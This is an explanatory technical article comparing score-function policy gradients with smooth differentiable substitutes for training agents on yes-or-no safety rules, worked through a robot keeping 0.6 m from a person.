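# Training agents on rules that have no gradient: score-function policy gradients versus differentiable relaxation

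## Why a yes-or-no rule gives no gradient, and two remedies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, a game player, a program that writes text) learns from the consequences of its actions. Many of its methods estimate how a score would change if each of the agent's adjustable parameters moved slightly. The list of these rates of change is called the gradient, and the methods use it to move all the parameters a small step in the direction that improves the score.

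Gradient-based training works well for scores that vary smoothly, but many rules that people want agents to obey give only a yes or no. For example, a robot either came within 0.6 m of a person or it did not. This verdict jumps at the boundary and is flat everywhere else, so it has no slope for training to follow. Researchers have two main remedies. One applies the exact rule to sampled behaviour and uses an identity from probability theory to turn the verdicts into a gradient. The other replaces the rule with a smooth approximation and differentiates that.

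### Policies, rollouts and the violation rate

A policy is the agent's trained rule for choosing actions. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a | s; θ), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, are θ. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish. The policy is random, and often the world is too, so the same θ can produce many different rollouts x, each with probability p(x; θ).

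The violation indicator V(x) is 1 when rollout x breaks the rule and 0 when it does not. Its average over rollouts is the violation rate, the probability that the policy breaks the rule:

ρ(θ) = E[V(x)]

For rollouts with many steps this definition hides a choice. Chen and colleagues count a rollout as safe only if the agent stays inside the safe set at every step, so one moment in the forbidden zone is enough to make V equal 1. The more common practice in the field is to add up a cost over the steps and cap its average, and they object that such a cap can hold even when every single rollout contains a violation. Suppose a rollout has 100 steps and the cap allows violations in 1% of them. A robot that brushes past someone for exactly one step in every run meets the cap, with a violation rate of 100%. (Fairness rules add a further twist, since they compare the rates of two groups.)

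### A robot, a person and 0.6 metres

A small example is enough to show the difficulty. A robot passes a person at distance d. Its policy draws d from a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.9 m and standard deviation σ = 0.15 m, and μ is the only parameter that training can change. A distance below 0.6 m breaks the rule. That threshold lies two standard deviations below the mean, so

ρ(μ) = Φ((0.6 − μ)/σ) = Φ(−2) ≈ 0.023

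where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The robot breaks the rule in 2.3% of its passes. Differentiating with respect to μ gives

dρ/dμ = −φ(−2)/σ = −0.054/0.15 ≈ −0.36 per metre

with φ the standard normal density. If the robot aims one centimetre wider, the violation rate falls by about a third of a percentage point, to 1.9%. So the violation rate has a perfectly good gradient, and the gradient points the right way.

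We now differentiate the rule itself, one rollout at a time, writing each distance as d = μ + σε, where ε is drawn from the standard normal. A draw of ε = −1 gives d = 0.75 m and V = 0, and shifting μ by a millimetre leaves V at 0. A draw of ε = −2.5 gives d = 0.525 m and V = 1, and the same shift leaves V at 1. The derivative is zero in both cases, as it is for every draw except one that puts d at exactly 0.6 m, which has probability zero. Averaging the derivatives over a million rollouts would therefore still give 0, but the correct answer is −0.36.

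Automatic differentiation, the standard tool, applies the chain rule to a program operation by operation. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) points out that comparisons such as "<" are piecewise constant, so their true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the tool computes that zero correctly. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes how the engine handles an if-else statement in ordinary code. The engine evaluates the condition, runs one branch and records only that branch. This is harmless when the condition doesn't depend on the parameters, but "d < 0.6" depends on μ, and the record contains nothing about the other branch.

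The derivative of an average need not equal the average of the derivatives. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the condition for swapping the two operations: for every fixed draw of the noise, the outcome must be a continuous function of the parameters. A step function isn't continuous, so it fails this condition. The missing 0.36 comes from draws near the boundary. When μ rises by a small amount h, the draws in a strip of width h cross the 0.6 m line. The probability of that strip is h times the density of d at 0.6 m, which is 0.36 per metre. No individual draw has a derivative that reflects the crossing.

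The condition requires continuity but not full smoothness. A penalty of max(0, 0.6 − d) has a kink at the boundary but no jump, so it meets the condition. The gradient of ρ exists only because the robot's behaviour is random. With σ = 0, the violation rate would itself be a step function of μ, and there would be no useful gradient to estimate.

### The score-function identity

The score-function remedy starts from the observation that V(x) does not contain θ. For a given rollout the verdict is fixed, and the parameters affect only how probable the rollout is. So one can write ρ as the integral of p(x; θ)V(x), differentiate p alone, and use the fact that the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. The result is

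∇ρ(θ) = E[ V(x) · ∇ log p(x; θ) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. To estimate the right-hand side, sample N rollouts, apply the exact rule to each, multiply each verdict by the gradient of that rollout's log-probability, and average. At no point does anyone differentiate the rule.

For a rollout of many steps, log p is a sum of terms for the agent's choices and terms for the world's responses. The world's terms do not contain θ, so they drop out of the gradient, leaving the sum over time steps of ∇ log π(a | s; θ). The method therefore needs no model of the world. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, notes that the method works with any function whose outcome one can simulate, including discrete functions and black-box simulators.

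For the robot, the derivative of log p with respect to μ is (d − μ)/σ². A pass at 0.8 m contributes zero because V is zero. A pass at 0.55 m contributes (0.55 − 0.9)/0.0225, or about −15.6. Roughly one pass in 44 breaks the rule. The contributions of those passes average −15.8, and −15.8 × 0.0228 recovers −0.36. The estimator is right on average, but most of its samples are zero and a few are large.

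The identity requires that the probabilities change smoothly with θ and that the range of possible outcomes not depend on θ. Mohamed and colleagues show how it can fail using a draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and θ. The mean rises at a rate of 1/2 as θ grows, but the score-function formula gives −1/2. The robot doesn't have this problem, because a normal distribution covers the whole line whatever its mean.

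Mohamed and colleagues trace the idea to several groups working independently in the 1960s, one of them on nuclear reactor design. Glynn (1990), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems*, developed it for computer simulations under the name of the likelihood ratio method. Glynn's opening example is a computer that sends a fraction θ of its jobs to one of two devices of different speeds, where the designer wants the θ that minimises the average time a job spends in the system. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, brought the method to neural networks and called it REINFORCE. Williams proved that, with one learning rate for all the weights, the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward. This holds for any baseline subtracted from the reward, as long as the baseline does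 not depend on the sampled action. The expression (d − μ)/σ² used above is Williams's formula for a unit with normally distributed output.

### The pathwise gradient of a smooth substitute

The other remedy gives up the exact rule during the gradient step. It replaces V(x) with a loss L(x) that stays close to 1 where the rule is broken and close to 0 where it is not, but passes between the two without a jump. It also rewrites the random outcome as a differentiable function of the parameters and of noise that does not depend on them, x = g(ε, θ). For the robot this is the formula already used, d = μ + σε. Swapping derivative and average is now legitimate, and the chain rule gives

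∇E[L(x)] = E[ L′(x) · ∇g(ε, θ) ]

where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outcome. This is the pathwise gradient. It is as old an idea in simulation research as it is a familiar one in machine learning. Glynn compared the likelihood ratio method with it under its earlier name, infinitesimal perturbation analysis, and judged it typically harder to apply but often more accurate. Williams's 1992 article contains it too, as a way of "backpropagating through random number generators".

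In the running example ∂d/∂μ = 1, so the pathwise gradient is the average slope of L at the sampled distances. Suppose L is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 around 0.6 m. Its slope is never exactly zero, so every rollout pushes the agent towards wider passes to some degree, even a pass at 0.65 m, which satisfies the exact rule.

However, the method computes the gradient of E[L], not of the violation rate. It also needs derivatives of everything between the parameters and the loss. This is trivial for a one-shot choice of distance, but a robot's position after 200 steps depends on physics and on how people react, so the method has to differentiate through the simulator.

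He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, describe pathwise gradients as the default for continuous variables because they typically have low variance and work with a single sample, whereas score-function estimates are unbiased but often noisy. Mohamed and colleagues are more cautious about pathwise gradients, whose variance has an upper bound that depends on the square of the loss's steepest slope. In their experiments with simple cost functions, the pathwise estimator became noisier than the score-function estimator once the cost function was sharp enough. This matters for yes-or-no rules because a differentiable function that closely approximates a step must be steep somewhere.

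### What "relaxation" means

The word relaxation has three uses in this literature, and only the two that involve smoothing are meant here.

Smoothing the rule is what the sigmoid does: a graded loss takes the place of the verdict "d < 0.6".

Smoothing a discrete choice deals with a different jump, in the agent's action rather than in the rule. A robot may have to pass on the left or on the right, and a language model has to pick one word. Even if the loss is smooth, picking one option is a jump. In *The Concrete Distribution*, Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) note that finding which of several numbers is largest has zero derivative except where the winner changes, and the derivative is undefined there. They replace the single pick with a random blend of the options, a method also called Gumbel-Softmax, and a temperature setting controls how close the blend is to a single option. They use the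 blend only in training and return to discrete choices at test time.

The remaining use of "relaxation" is to permit some violations, which has nothing to do with derivatives. Chen and colleagues define a policy as (1 − δ)-safe if it stays within the safe set for a whole rollout with probability at least 1 − δ, and they describe the cap on average cost as a "relaxed framework". *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also attaches an allowed violation probability to each constraint. The robot already complies with δ = 0.05, but with δ = 0.01 it would have to raise its mean distance to about 0.95 m. The tolerance sets how low the violation rate must be, but the verdict on any single pass is still a step, so training still needs one of the two remedies to reach that rate.

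### Bias, variance and mean squared error

To compare the remedies one needs a measure of how good a gradient estimate is. Arya, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *GradInf*, ask two statistical things of an estimator. It should be unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true gradient, and it should have low variance, meaning that it scatters little from sample to sample. Bias is the gap between the estimator's average and the true gradient, which for a safety rule is the gradient of the violation rate. When one averages N independent samples, the expected squared distance from the true gradient is

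mean squared error = bias² + variance/N

More rollouts reduce the variance of a gradient estimate but not its bias. A score-function estimate is unbiased, so it keeps improving with more rollouts. A smooth substitute may give a steadier estimate from the first few rollouts, but its mean squared error levels off at the square of its bias.

The robot example also shows that mean squared error can be misleading when comparing gradient estimators. Differentiating the raw indicator always gives zero, so the variance is 0, the bias is 0.36, and the mean squared error is 0.13 for any number of rollouts N. The score-function estimator has no bias and a variance of about 5.7 per rollout, so its mean squared error is about 5.7/N. With 1,000 rollouts, its typical error is 0.075, about a fifth of the gradient. With fewer than 44 rollouts, it has a higher mean squared error than the constant zero. Yet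 over many small steps the noisy estimate would, on average, move the robot away from the person, while the constant zero would leave it at 0.9 m.

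## The case for training on the exact rule

A working rule about personal space usually needs more than a single threshold such as "d < 0.6". It might allow 0.4 m in a doorway, require more room when the robot approaches from behind, and make an exception for emergency braking. Such a rule takes about a dozen lines of code, and score-function training can use that code unchanged because it needs only the code's output for each rollout. Engineers don't have to write a smooth version of "from behind" or choose a temperature for each clause. If a regulator amends the rule, an engineer edits the code and trains again. Training also reduces the same violation count that an auditor would later check.

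The argument also applies to the agent's environment. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) studied systems with discontinuous physics, such as a thrown ball that either clears a wall or hits it. They proved that the score-function gradient stays unbiased when both the dynamics and the cost are discontinuous, under mild conditions: normally distributed noise on the actions, a policy that is differentiable in its parameters, and dynamics and costs that do not grow too fast.

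Language-model training already relies on this freedom on a large scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks each of the model's answers as right or wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give examples of such programs, which compare final answers in mathematics, run tests on code, or parse structured output. Success rates and violation rates are both averages of yes-or-no results, so findings about one carry over to the other with the sign reversed. Most recent work on baselines comes from this field, where the prompt (the question given to the model) corresponds to the robot's starting situation.

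### One update, step by step

In the robot example, μ = 0.9 m, σ = 0.15 m and the violation rate is 2.3%. The robot makes four passes, and the checker gives a verdict on each one. The trainer subtracts a baseline from each verdict, then multiplies the result by the gradient of that pass's log-probability, (d − μ)/σ². The baseline here is 0.023, the violation rate estimated from earlier batches.

| Distance d (m) | Verdict V | V − 0.023 | (d − 0.9)/0.0225 | Product |
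|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0 | −0.023 | 6.67 | −0.15 |
| 0.93 | 0 | −0.023 | 1.33 | −0.03 |
| 0.78 | 0 | −0.023 | −5.33 | 0.12 |
| 0.57 | 1 | 0.977 | −14.67 | −14.33 |

The products average −3.6 per metre. To lower the violation rate, the update moves μ against the gradient. A step size of 0.001 raises the mean distance from 0.9 m to 0.9036 m, and the cycle repeats with new passes.

This estimate has the right sign but is ten times the true gradient of −0.36. About 91% of four-pass batches contain no violation and give estimates close to zero, so the estimates from the other 9% must be large for the average to equal the true gradient.

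The baseline doesn't change the average because, as Mohamed and colleagues show, the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over the policy's samples. It does change individual contributions. The three compliant passes would contribute nothing without the baseline, but with it the pass at 1.05 m adds a small push towards wider passes and the pass at 0.78 m adds one towards narrower ones.

### Reward-to-go and learned baselines

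A rollout of 200 steps has 200 log-probability gradients, and the plain estimator multiplies all of them by the same verdict, V. Suppose the robot first comes too close at step 40. Nothing it does in the remaining 160 steps can change V, so those 160 terms average zero and add only noise. Reward-to-go leaves them out by weighting each action's gradient only with costs that arise at or after that action. *Loaded DiCE* (Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, 2019) obtains this form by rearranging the sum of rewards, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. The reduction in variance can be large when a rule adds up a cost over many steps. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the variance can grow with the square of the number of terms in the cost, including terms that the parameter does not affect.

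A baseline may also depend on the state. Violations are more likely in a crowded corridor than in an empty hall, so a verdict of 1 is less informative in the corridor. Many methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict the outcome from each state. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two uses of the critic. A poor critic affects only the variance of the gradient estimate when it serves as a baseline, but its errors bias the gradient if its predictions replace part of the sampled outcome. Generalised advantage estimation, a popular formula, has a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how much it relies on these predictions. At 1 it uses only sampled rewards, and at 0 it uses the next reward plus the critic's prediction of the rest, which reduces variance but introduces bias.

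In *ABC*, Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) compared the two uses on language models learning mathematics. Using a critic as a baseline cut the gradient's variance by about 30%. Their own estimator also subtracts the critic's estimate of how much each later action helped, then adds an exactly computed correction that keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. When they fed the critic's estimates directly into the gradient, training was ahead at first but then slowed, while the unbiased version kept improving. Reducing the variance raised their smallest model's average score on the MATH500 benchmark from 29.5% with plain REINFORCE to 53.2% with their method. However, they first had to train the critic on about 8.2 million stored answers.

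Even a perfect critic is not always the best baseline. Pan and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. When the policy picks the rewarded action 90% of the time, using the exact expected reward as the baseline raises the variance 64-fold, from 0.0009 without a baseline to 0.0576. In this example, that baseline increases the variance whenever the probability of picking the rewarded action exceeds two thirds. The variance-minimising baseline also depends on the size of each log-probability gradient, which takes a lot of computation for a large network, so most trainers use the expected reward instead. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a variance-optimal baseline and a learning rate that depends on the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. Each,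 used alone, improved the training of a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Baselines from groups of rollouts

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) notes that a language model's critic is typically as large as the model itself and notoriously unstable to train. A less demanding alternative is to sample several rollouts from the same starting situation and compare them. The leave-one-out baseline for a rollout is the average reward of the other rollouts in its group. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient is unbiased whenever a rollout's baseline is independent of that rollout, and the leave-one-out baseline meets this condition by construction.

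Subtracting the plain group average biases the gradient, because each rollout's reward is part of its own baseline. Bay and Yearick show that the result is exactly (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out result, where G is the group size. With four rollouts, the gradient is a quarter too small but points in the right direction, so a larger learning rate makes up for the difference.

The greater weakness is that groups are small. According to Zeng and colleagues, even industrial training runs often use 16 or fewer rollouts per prompt, so the baseline is a noisy estimate. To reduce this noise, they move each group's leave-one-out average part of the way towards the average of the other groups in the batch. They move it further when the groups are noisy, and less when the prompts differ widely in difficulty. In four training set-ups, this cut the gradient's variance by 11% to 67% compared with leave-one-out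 alone, and the gradient remained unbiased.

Instead of using groups, Xu and Ding use a running estimate of the success rate on each prompt as the baseline. The estimate discounts old results faster when the policy has changed a lot. They take the baseline before adding the current verdict to the estimate, so the baseline is independent of that verdict. Across five hard mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.4 percentage points higher than with the standard group method. However, their system also prioritises prompts of uncertain difficulty, so the baseline is not the only difference between the two methods.

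### Where PPO and GRPO depart from the exact gradient

Most trainers do not run pure REINFORCE. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually uses a critic, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with a group average. Both give up some of the guarantee for speed and stability.

To save rollouts, some policy-gradient algorithms take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the samples come from an outdated policy, so the algorithm multiplies each sample's term by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. This ratio corrects for changes in how often the policy chooses an action in a given state, but not for changes in how often it reaches that state. Later steps also partly fit noise in the batch.

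Clipping limits how far these repeated steps can go. With a clipping range of 0.2, a penalised action stops contributing once its probability falls below 80% of the old value, and a rewarded one stops once its probability rises above 120%. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) calculates that clipping removes updates that would push the policy further in the direction it has already moved. For the robot, clipping first removes the rare violating passes, which carry nearly all the information. A violating pass at 0.55 m stops contributing once the mean distance has grown by 1.4 cm. A compliant pass at 0.93 m never reaches the limit within that batch, because its probability rises by at most 2% however wide the robot goes.

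Clipping may do little harm in the long run. The first step on a fresh batch always has a ratio of 1, so clipping is inactive. Where the average gradient is zero, that step leaves the policy unchanged, and so do the later ones. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes this argument and tests it. In runs with exact averages, clipping affected 54–100% of samples early in training, yet every run ended at the same point as the unclipped update. The argument does not cover the path to that point or the effect of reusing a finite batch.

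GRPO's remaining step, dividing each group's centred rewards by their standard deviation, has a more lasting effect. Bay and Yearick explain that, for yes-or-no verdicts, this changes the objective from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p in the limit of large groups. A change in the violation rate ρ then has a weight of 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is 2 at a rate of 50% and 6.7 at the robot's 2.3%. Cutting violations from 2% to 1% in a quiet hall therefore counts as much as cutting them from 50% to about 46% in a busy corridor, although the cut in the corridor prevents four times as many violations per hundred passes.

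Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that in a single large group the division only rescales the gradient, with a remaining error that shrinks in proportion to 1/G. But a batch contains many groups with different scales, so the division changes the direction of their summed gradient. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an automatic step size. Zeng and colleagues leave it out, citing earlier findings that it biases the objective without improving results. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, the success rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Someone who wants to put more weight on rare violations might choose the division, but the agent would no longer be minimising the average violation rate.

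### The cost of rare violations

The variance is about 5.7 per pass, so estimating the robot's gradient with a standard error of 10%, or 0.036, takes 5.7/0.036², or about 4,400 passes. Using the violation rate as the baseline reduces the variance by only about 4%, to 5.4. The best possible constant baseline, 0.13, would reduce it by 13%. Suh and colleagues use the outcome of a rollout without noise as their baseline. For this robot, that rollout is a compliant pass at 0.9 m, so the baseline is 0 and doesn't reduce the variance.

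Baselines help much more when the most common outcome has a nonzero score. If the trainer scored compliance as 1 and violation as 0, the variance without a baseline would be 38.5, and subtracting the average score would remove 86% of it. Scoring violations as 1 already gives compliance, the common outcome, a score of zero, so there is little to subtract.

The remaining difficulty is that violations are rare. The 4,400 passes contain about 100 violations, and that number determines the accuracy of the gradient estimate. If training moves the robot out to a mean of 1.05 m, the violation rate drops to 0.13%, and a 10% standard error takes about 74,000 passes, which again contain about 100 violations. Training does not need such accuracy at every step, since errors in successive small steps partly cancel. But the agent learns less from each rollout as it gets better at obeying the rule. In a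 simulator, the extra rollouts take computing time. On a real robot, one accurate gradient would require about a hundred breaches of a person's space.

The problem is clearest in batches with no violations. At the original violation rate of 2.3%, these make up 23% of batches of 64 passes and 83% of groups of eight. Without a baseline, the estimate from such a batch is exactly zero. Leave-one-out and GRPO also give no gradient, because the group average is zero too. A fixed baseline of 0.023 does produce an estimate, but it is weak. In a batch of 64 with no violations, it averages −0.008 with a scatter of 0.018, and it points towards the person about a third of the time.

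In language-model training, groups of samples that yield no gradient because they all receive the same reward are called silent groups. Bay and Yearick calculate the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the prompt and G is the group size. Using one model's recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of prompts yield no gradient with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. A method called DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples replacements. In their simulation it learned fastest, but it had to draw 3.5 times as many samples. For mathematics, a trainer can also choose problems that the model solves about half the time. This is less practical for a safety rule, because the goal is a policy that almost never breaks it. Unlike a constant baseline, a smooth approximation of the rule used as a control variate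 can add information from near misses.

### A variance bound without steepness

Suh and colleagues give a general limit on the noise. For N rollouts of H steps, with n-dimensional actions and normal noise of standard deviation σ on each action,

variance ≤ (B_V² · B_π² / N) · (H · n / σ²)

where B_V is the largest possible total cost and B_π is the greatest sensitivity of the policy's actions to its parameters. For a yes-or-no rule B_V is 1. For the robot's single choice of distance, the bound is 44 per rollout, well above the actual 5.7. For 200 steps with two-dimensional actions and nothing else changed, it is 400 times larger, about 17,800.

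The score-function formula contains no derivative of the rule or of the physics, so a cliff adds no more noise than a gentle slope with the same range. The noise in a pathwise gradient does depend on those slopes. Suh and colleagues compared the two when optimising how one block pushes another through a springy contact. The pathwise gradient did better with a soft spring, and the score-function gradient did better with a spring 100 times stiffer. This tolerance of steep slopes is the strongest theoretical point in favour of exact rules, though long rollouts can erase the advantage.

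The noise σ appears in the denominator, so a more erratic policy is easier to train. If the robot doubled its noise to 0.3 m at the same mean distance, reaching a 10% standard error would take about 580 passes instead of 4,400, but its violation rate would be 16%, which is too high for service.

### Whose violation rate?

The score-function estimator is unbiased for the violation rate of the randomised policy, but that rate can change if the policy's noise is switched off after training. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) studies this practice and explains that it is appealing because users often demand a deterministic policy for reliability, safety and traceability.

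In the example so far, turning off the noise helps. The robot passes at exactly 0.9 m every time and never breaks the rule. But turning off the noise can also make violations more frequent. Suppose that 2% of encounters take place in a narrow gap, where the policy aims for 0.58 m, and that it aims for 1.0 m elsewhere. With noise of 0.15 m, the robot breaks the rule in 55% of the narrow encounters and 0.4% of the others, or 1.5% overall. Without noise, it breaks the rule in every narrow encounter and in no others, so the rate rises to 2% and exceeds a 1.5% cap that the policy met in training.

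Montenegro and colleagues prove that their method can still reach the best deterministic policy, under conditions that include a limit on how misleading the gradient may be far from the optimum. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, shows how much performance can be lost when the noise is switched off. In the worst case, the deployed policy falls short of the best deterministic one by at least 0.28 · L · √d · σ, where d is the number of action dimensions and L limits how steeply performance can change. Unlike the variance bound, this shortfall depends on steepness, and a yes-or-no rule in an otherwise predictable world has no finite L. Randomness that persists after deployment, such as the unpredictable movements of pedestrians, can smooth the violation rate again.

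Noise in training can also protect an agent from failure. Suh and colleagues describe a task in which a ball must strike a pivoting bar as effectively as possible without missing it. Optimizing the noise-free objective leads to a miss. The noisy objective has its optimum at a safe margin, because some samples miss and worsen the average result. The robot's 0.9 m is a similar margin.

A trainer can narrow the gap by reducing the noise as training proceeds, but this makes violations rarer wherever the policy already complies. At a mean of 0.9 m, lowering σ from 0.15 m to 0.10 m raises the number of passes required from 4,400 to 74,000, the same as before. The trainer can also test the noise-free policy directly, without a gradient, by running the checker and counting violations. Measuring a 2% violation rate to within 10% of its value takes about 4,900 rollouts.

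## The case for a differentiable substitute

In a batch of 64 passes with no violation, some came within 0.65 m of the person and others stayed beyond 1.2 m. The closer passes are more worrying. A smooth loss keeps this information, which the exact rule discards by scoring every pass 0.

Suppose the trainer replaces the verdict with

L(d) = Φ((0.6 − d)/t)

where Φ is again the normal distribution function and t is the temperature, here in metres. The loss is close to 0 for wide passes, 0.5 at exactly 0.6 m, and close to 1 for passes well inside the limit. Its slope is negative at every distance. Take t = 0.15 and the three compliant passes from the earlier worked update. The slope is −1.29 per metre at 0.78 m, −0.24 at 0.93 m and −0.03 at 1.05 m. All three push the robot away from the person, the closest pass pushes hardest, and the average is −0.52 without a single violation. In the score-function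 update the same three passes nearly cancelled out.

Over many violation-free batches of 64 passes, the smooth gradient averages −0.65 with a scatter of 0.09. The score-function estimate with a fixed baseline is close to zero in these batches and often has the wrong sign.

The advantage grows as the robot improves. At a mean distance of 1.05 m, estimating the gradient with a 10% standard error takes about 74,000 passes with the exact rule and about 420 with the smooth loss. However, those 420 passes measure the slope of the smooth loss, which is −0.20 at that distance, while the slope of the violation rate is only −0.03. Training on the smooth loss therefore keeps pushing the robot outwards after there is little left to gain.

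### What the method needs

To build a differentiable substitute, the trainer has to know which quantities the rule depends on. "Keep 0.6 m away" depends on a distance, which any simulator can compute. There is no formula to smooth for "Do not make people uncomfortable", because nobody has written down what it depends on.

The policy does not need to observe these quantities. In *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a drone that receives only a coarse depth image and its own motion. The training penalty used the true distance to the nearest obstacle, which the simulator provides.

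The chain of derivatives from the policy's parameters to those quantities must also be unbroken. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along this chain, so over hundreds of steps the gradient can explode or vanish.

Where no differentiable simulator exists, engineers can fit one to data. Kirsch, Sgadari and colleagues (2026) did this for a heating network in *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks*, using 20 days of simulated operation and a model with 820 trainable parameters. They warn that training then tends to steer the controller towards situations where the fitted model's errors lower the loss. They added penalties for physically impossible behaviour, such as water flowing backwards through a boiler.

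### Smoothing a threshold

An S-shaped curve such as Φ or the sigmoid stays closest to the original verdict, but it is nearly flat far from the boundary on both sides, so the worst offenders learn almost nothing. At t = 0.05, the slope for a robot that passes at 0.3 m is about one ten-millionth per metre.

A hinge, max(0, 0.6 − d), has a slope of −1 for every violation, however deep, and a slope of zero on the compliant side. Near misses therefore again add no penalty unless the trainer starts the penalty earlier, for example at 1 m. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), rounds off the hinge's corner and keeps a small slope on the compliant side. Kirsch and colleagues squared the softplus so that the penalty rises faster as the violation deepens. One of their rules was that water should reach every customer at 65 °C or more.

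Distance-based costs work in much the same way. Li and colleagues' main penalty starts once the drone comes within a set risk distance of an obstacle. It equals the square of the shortfall from that distance multiplied by the speed of approach, which is held constant when the gradient is computed.

These penalties measure how badly the agent breaks the rule, whereas the violation rate measures how often. Under the plain hinge, one pass at 0.3 m receives the same penalty as 30 passes at 0.59 m, though an auditor would count one violation in the first case and 30 in the second. For personal space, the depth of a violation may be the better measure of harm. Depth is a poor match for rules that depend only on counts, such as equal acceptance rates, where researchers often substitute a linear score for the step.

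### How sharp should the substitute be?

For the loss built from Φ, the effect of the temperature has an exact form. Averaging L over the robot's passes gives Φ((0.6 − μ)/√(σ² + t²)), which is the violation rate of a robot with extra noise of standard deviation t. With μ = 0.9 m and σ = 0.15 m, the results are:

| Gradient method | Average loss | Average gradient (per metre) | Bias | Variance per pass |
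|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, t = 0.15 m | 7.9% | −0.69 | −0.33 | 0.6 |
| Substitute, t = 0.05 m | 2.9% | −0.42 | −0.06 | 2.0 |
| Substitute, t = 0.01 m | 2.3% | −0.36 | −0.002 | 10.1 |
| Score function, exact rule | 2.3% | −0.36 | 0 | 5.7 |

As the substitute sharpens, its bias falls and its variance rises. At low temperatures the variance is roughly 0.1/t. The steepest slope grows in proportion to 1/t, while the share of passes close enough to the boundary to be affected by it shrinks in proportion to t. At temperatures below about 1.8 cm, the substitute is noisier than the score-function estimator and still slightly biased. At t = 0.01, about 39% of batches of 64 contain no pass within 2 cm of the boundary, so the estimates from those batches are close to zero, an effect known as empirical bias.

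At the moderate setting of t = 0.05, the substitute has a lower mean squared error than the score-function estimator for batches of up to about 1,100 passes. Even at the crude setting of t = 0.15, its error is lower for batches of up to about 46 passes.

In this example the bias only changes the length of the step, because there is one parameter and the gradient's sign is always right. The bias matters more when the trainer has to stop at a set limit. Suppose the trainer caps the average smooth loss at 2.3%, mistaking it for the violation rate. At t = 0.15 the robot then settles at a mean distance of 1.02 m instead of 0.9 m. The extra distance is safe, but the robot may have to take long detours or be unable to use the corridor at all. A trainer can avoid this by checking the cap against the exact rule and using the smooth loss only for the gradient.

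### "Always" and "eventually"

Many rules cover a whole rollout, and Signal Temporal Logic is a formal language for expressing them, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu et al., 2026) uses its standard numerical interpretation, called robustness. Each basic condition has a margin that is positive when the condition holds, such as d − 0.6 for the condition d > 0.6. "Always" takes the minimum margin over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. A positive result means that the rollout obeys the rule.

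Taking the margin instead of the verdict already removes the jump, so pathwise gradients are legitimate. But the gradient of a minimum reaches only the single worst moment, and it switches abruptly when another moment becomes the worst. Smooth versions spread it over several moments. *STLCG++* (2025) gives the two usual formulas, which for a maximum over margins x₁ … x_N are

log-sum-exp: t · log Σ exp(xᵢ/t)

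weighted average: Σ xᵢ exp(xᵢ/t) / Σ exp(xᵢ/t)

Negating the margins, taking their smooth maximum, and negating the result gives the smooth minimum. *GradSTL* (2025) includes a computer-checked proof that its smooth minimum and maximum approach the exact ones as the smoothing goes to zero.

The choice of formula matters at any practical temperature because the errors have different signs. Suppose a rollout has ten steps, and the robot keeps a margin of 0.10 m in nine of them but is 1 cm too close in the other. The exact minimum is −0.01. At t = 0.05, the log-sum-exp minimum is −0.045, which correctly indicates a violation, while the weighted average is +0.045, which wrongly indicates none. For "eventually", log-sum-exp can give the wrong sign instead. If the robot must reach a charging point and misses by 5 cm at all ten steps, the log-sum-exp maximum is +0.065, which wrongly indicates success,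 while the weighted average is correctly negative.

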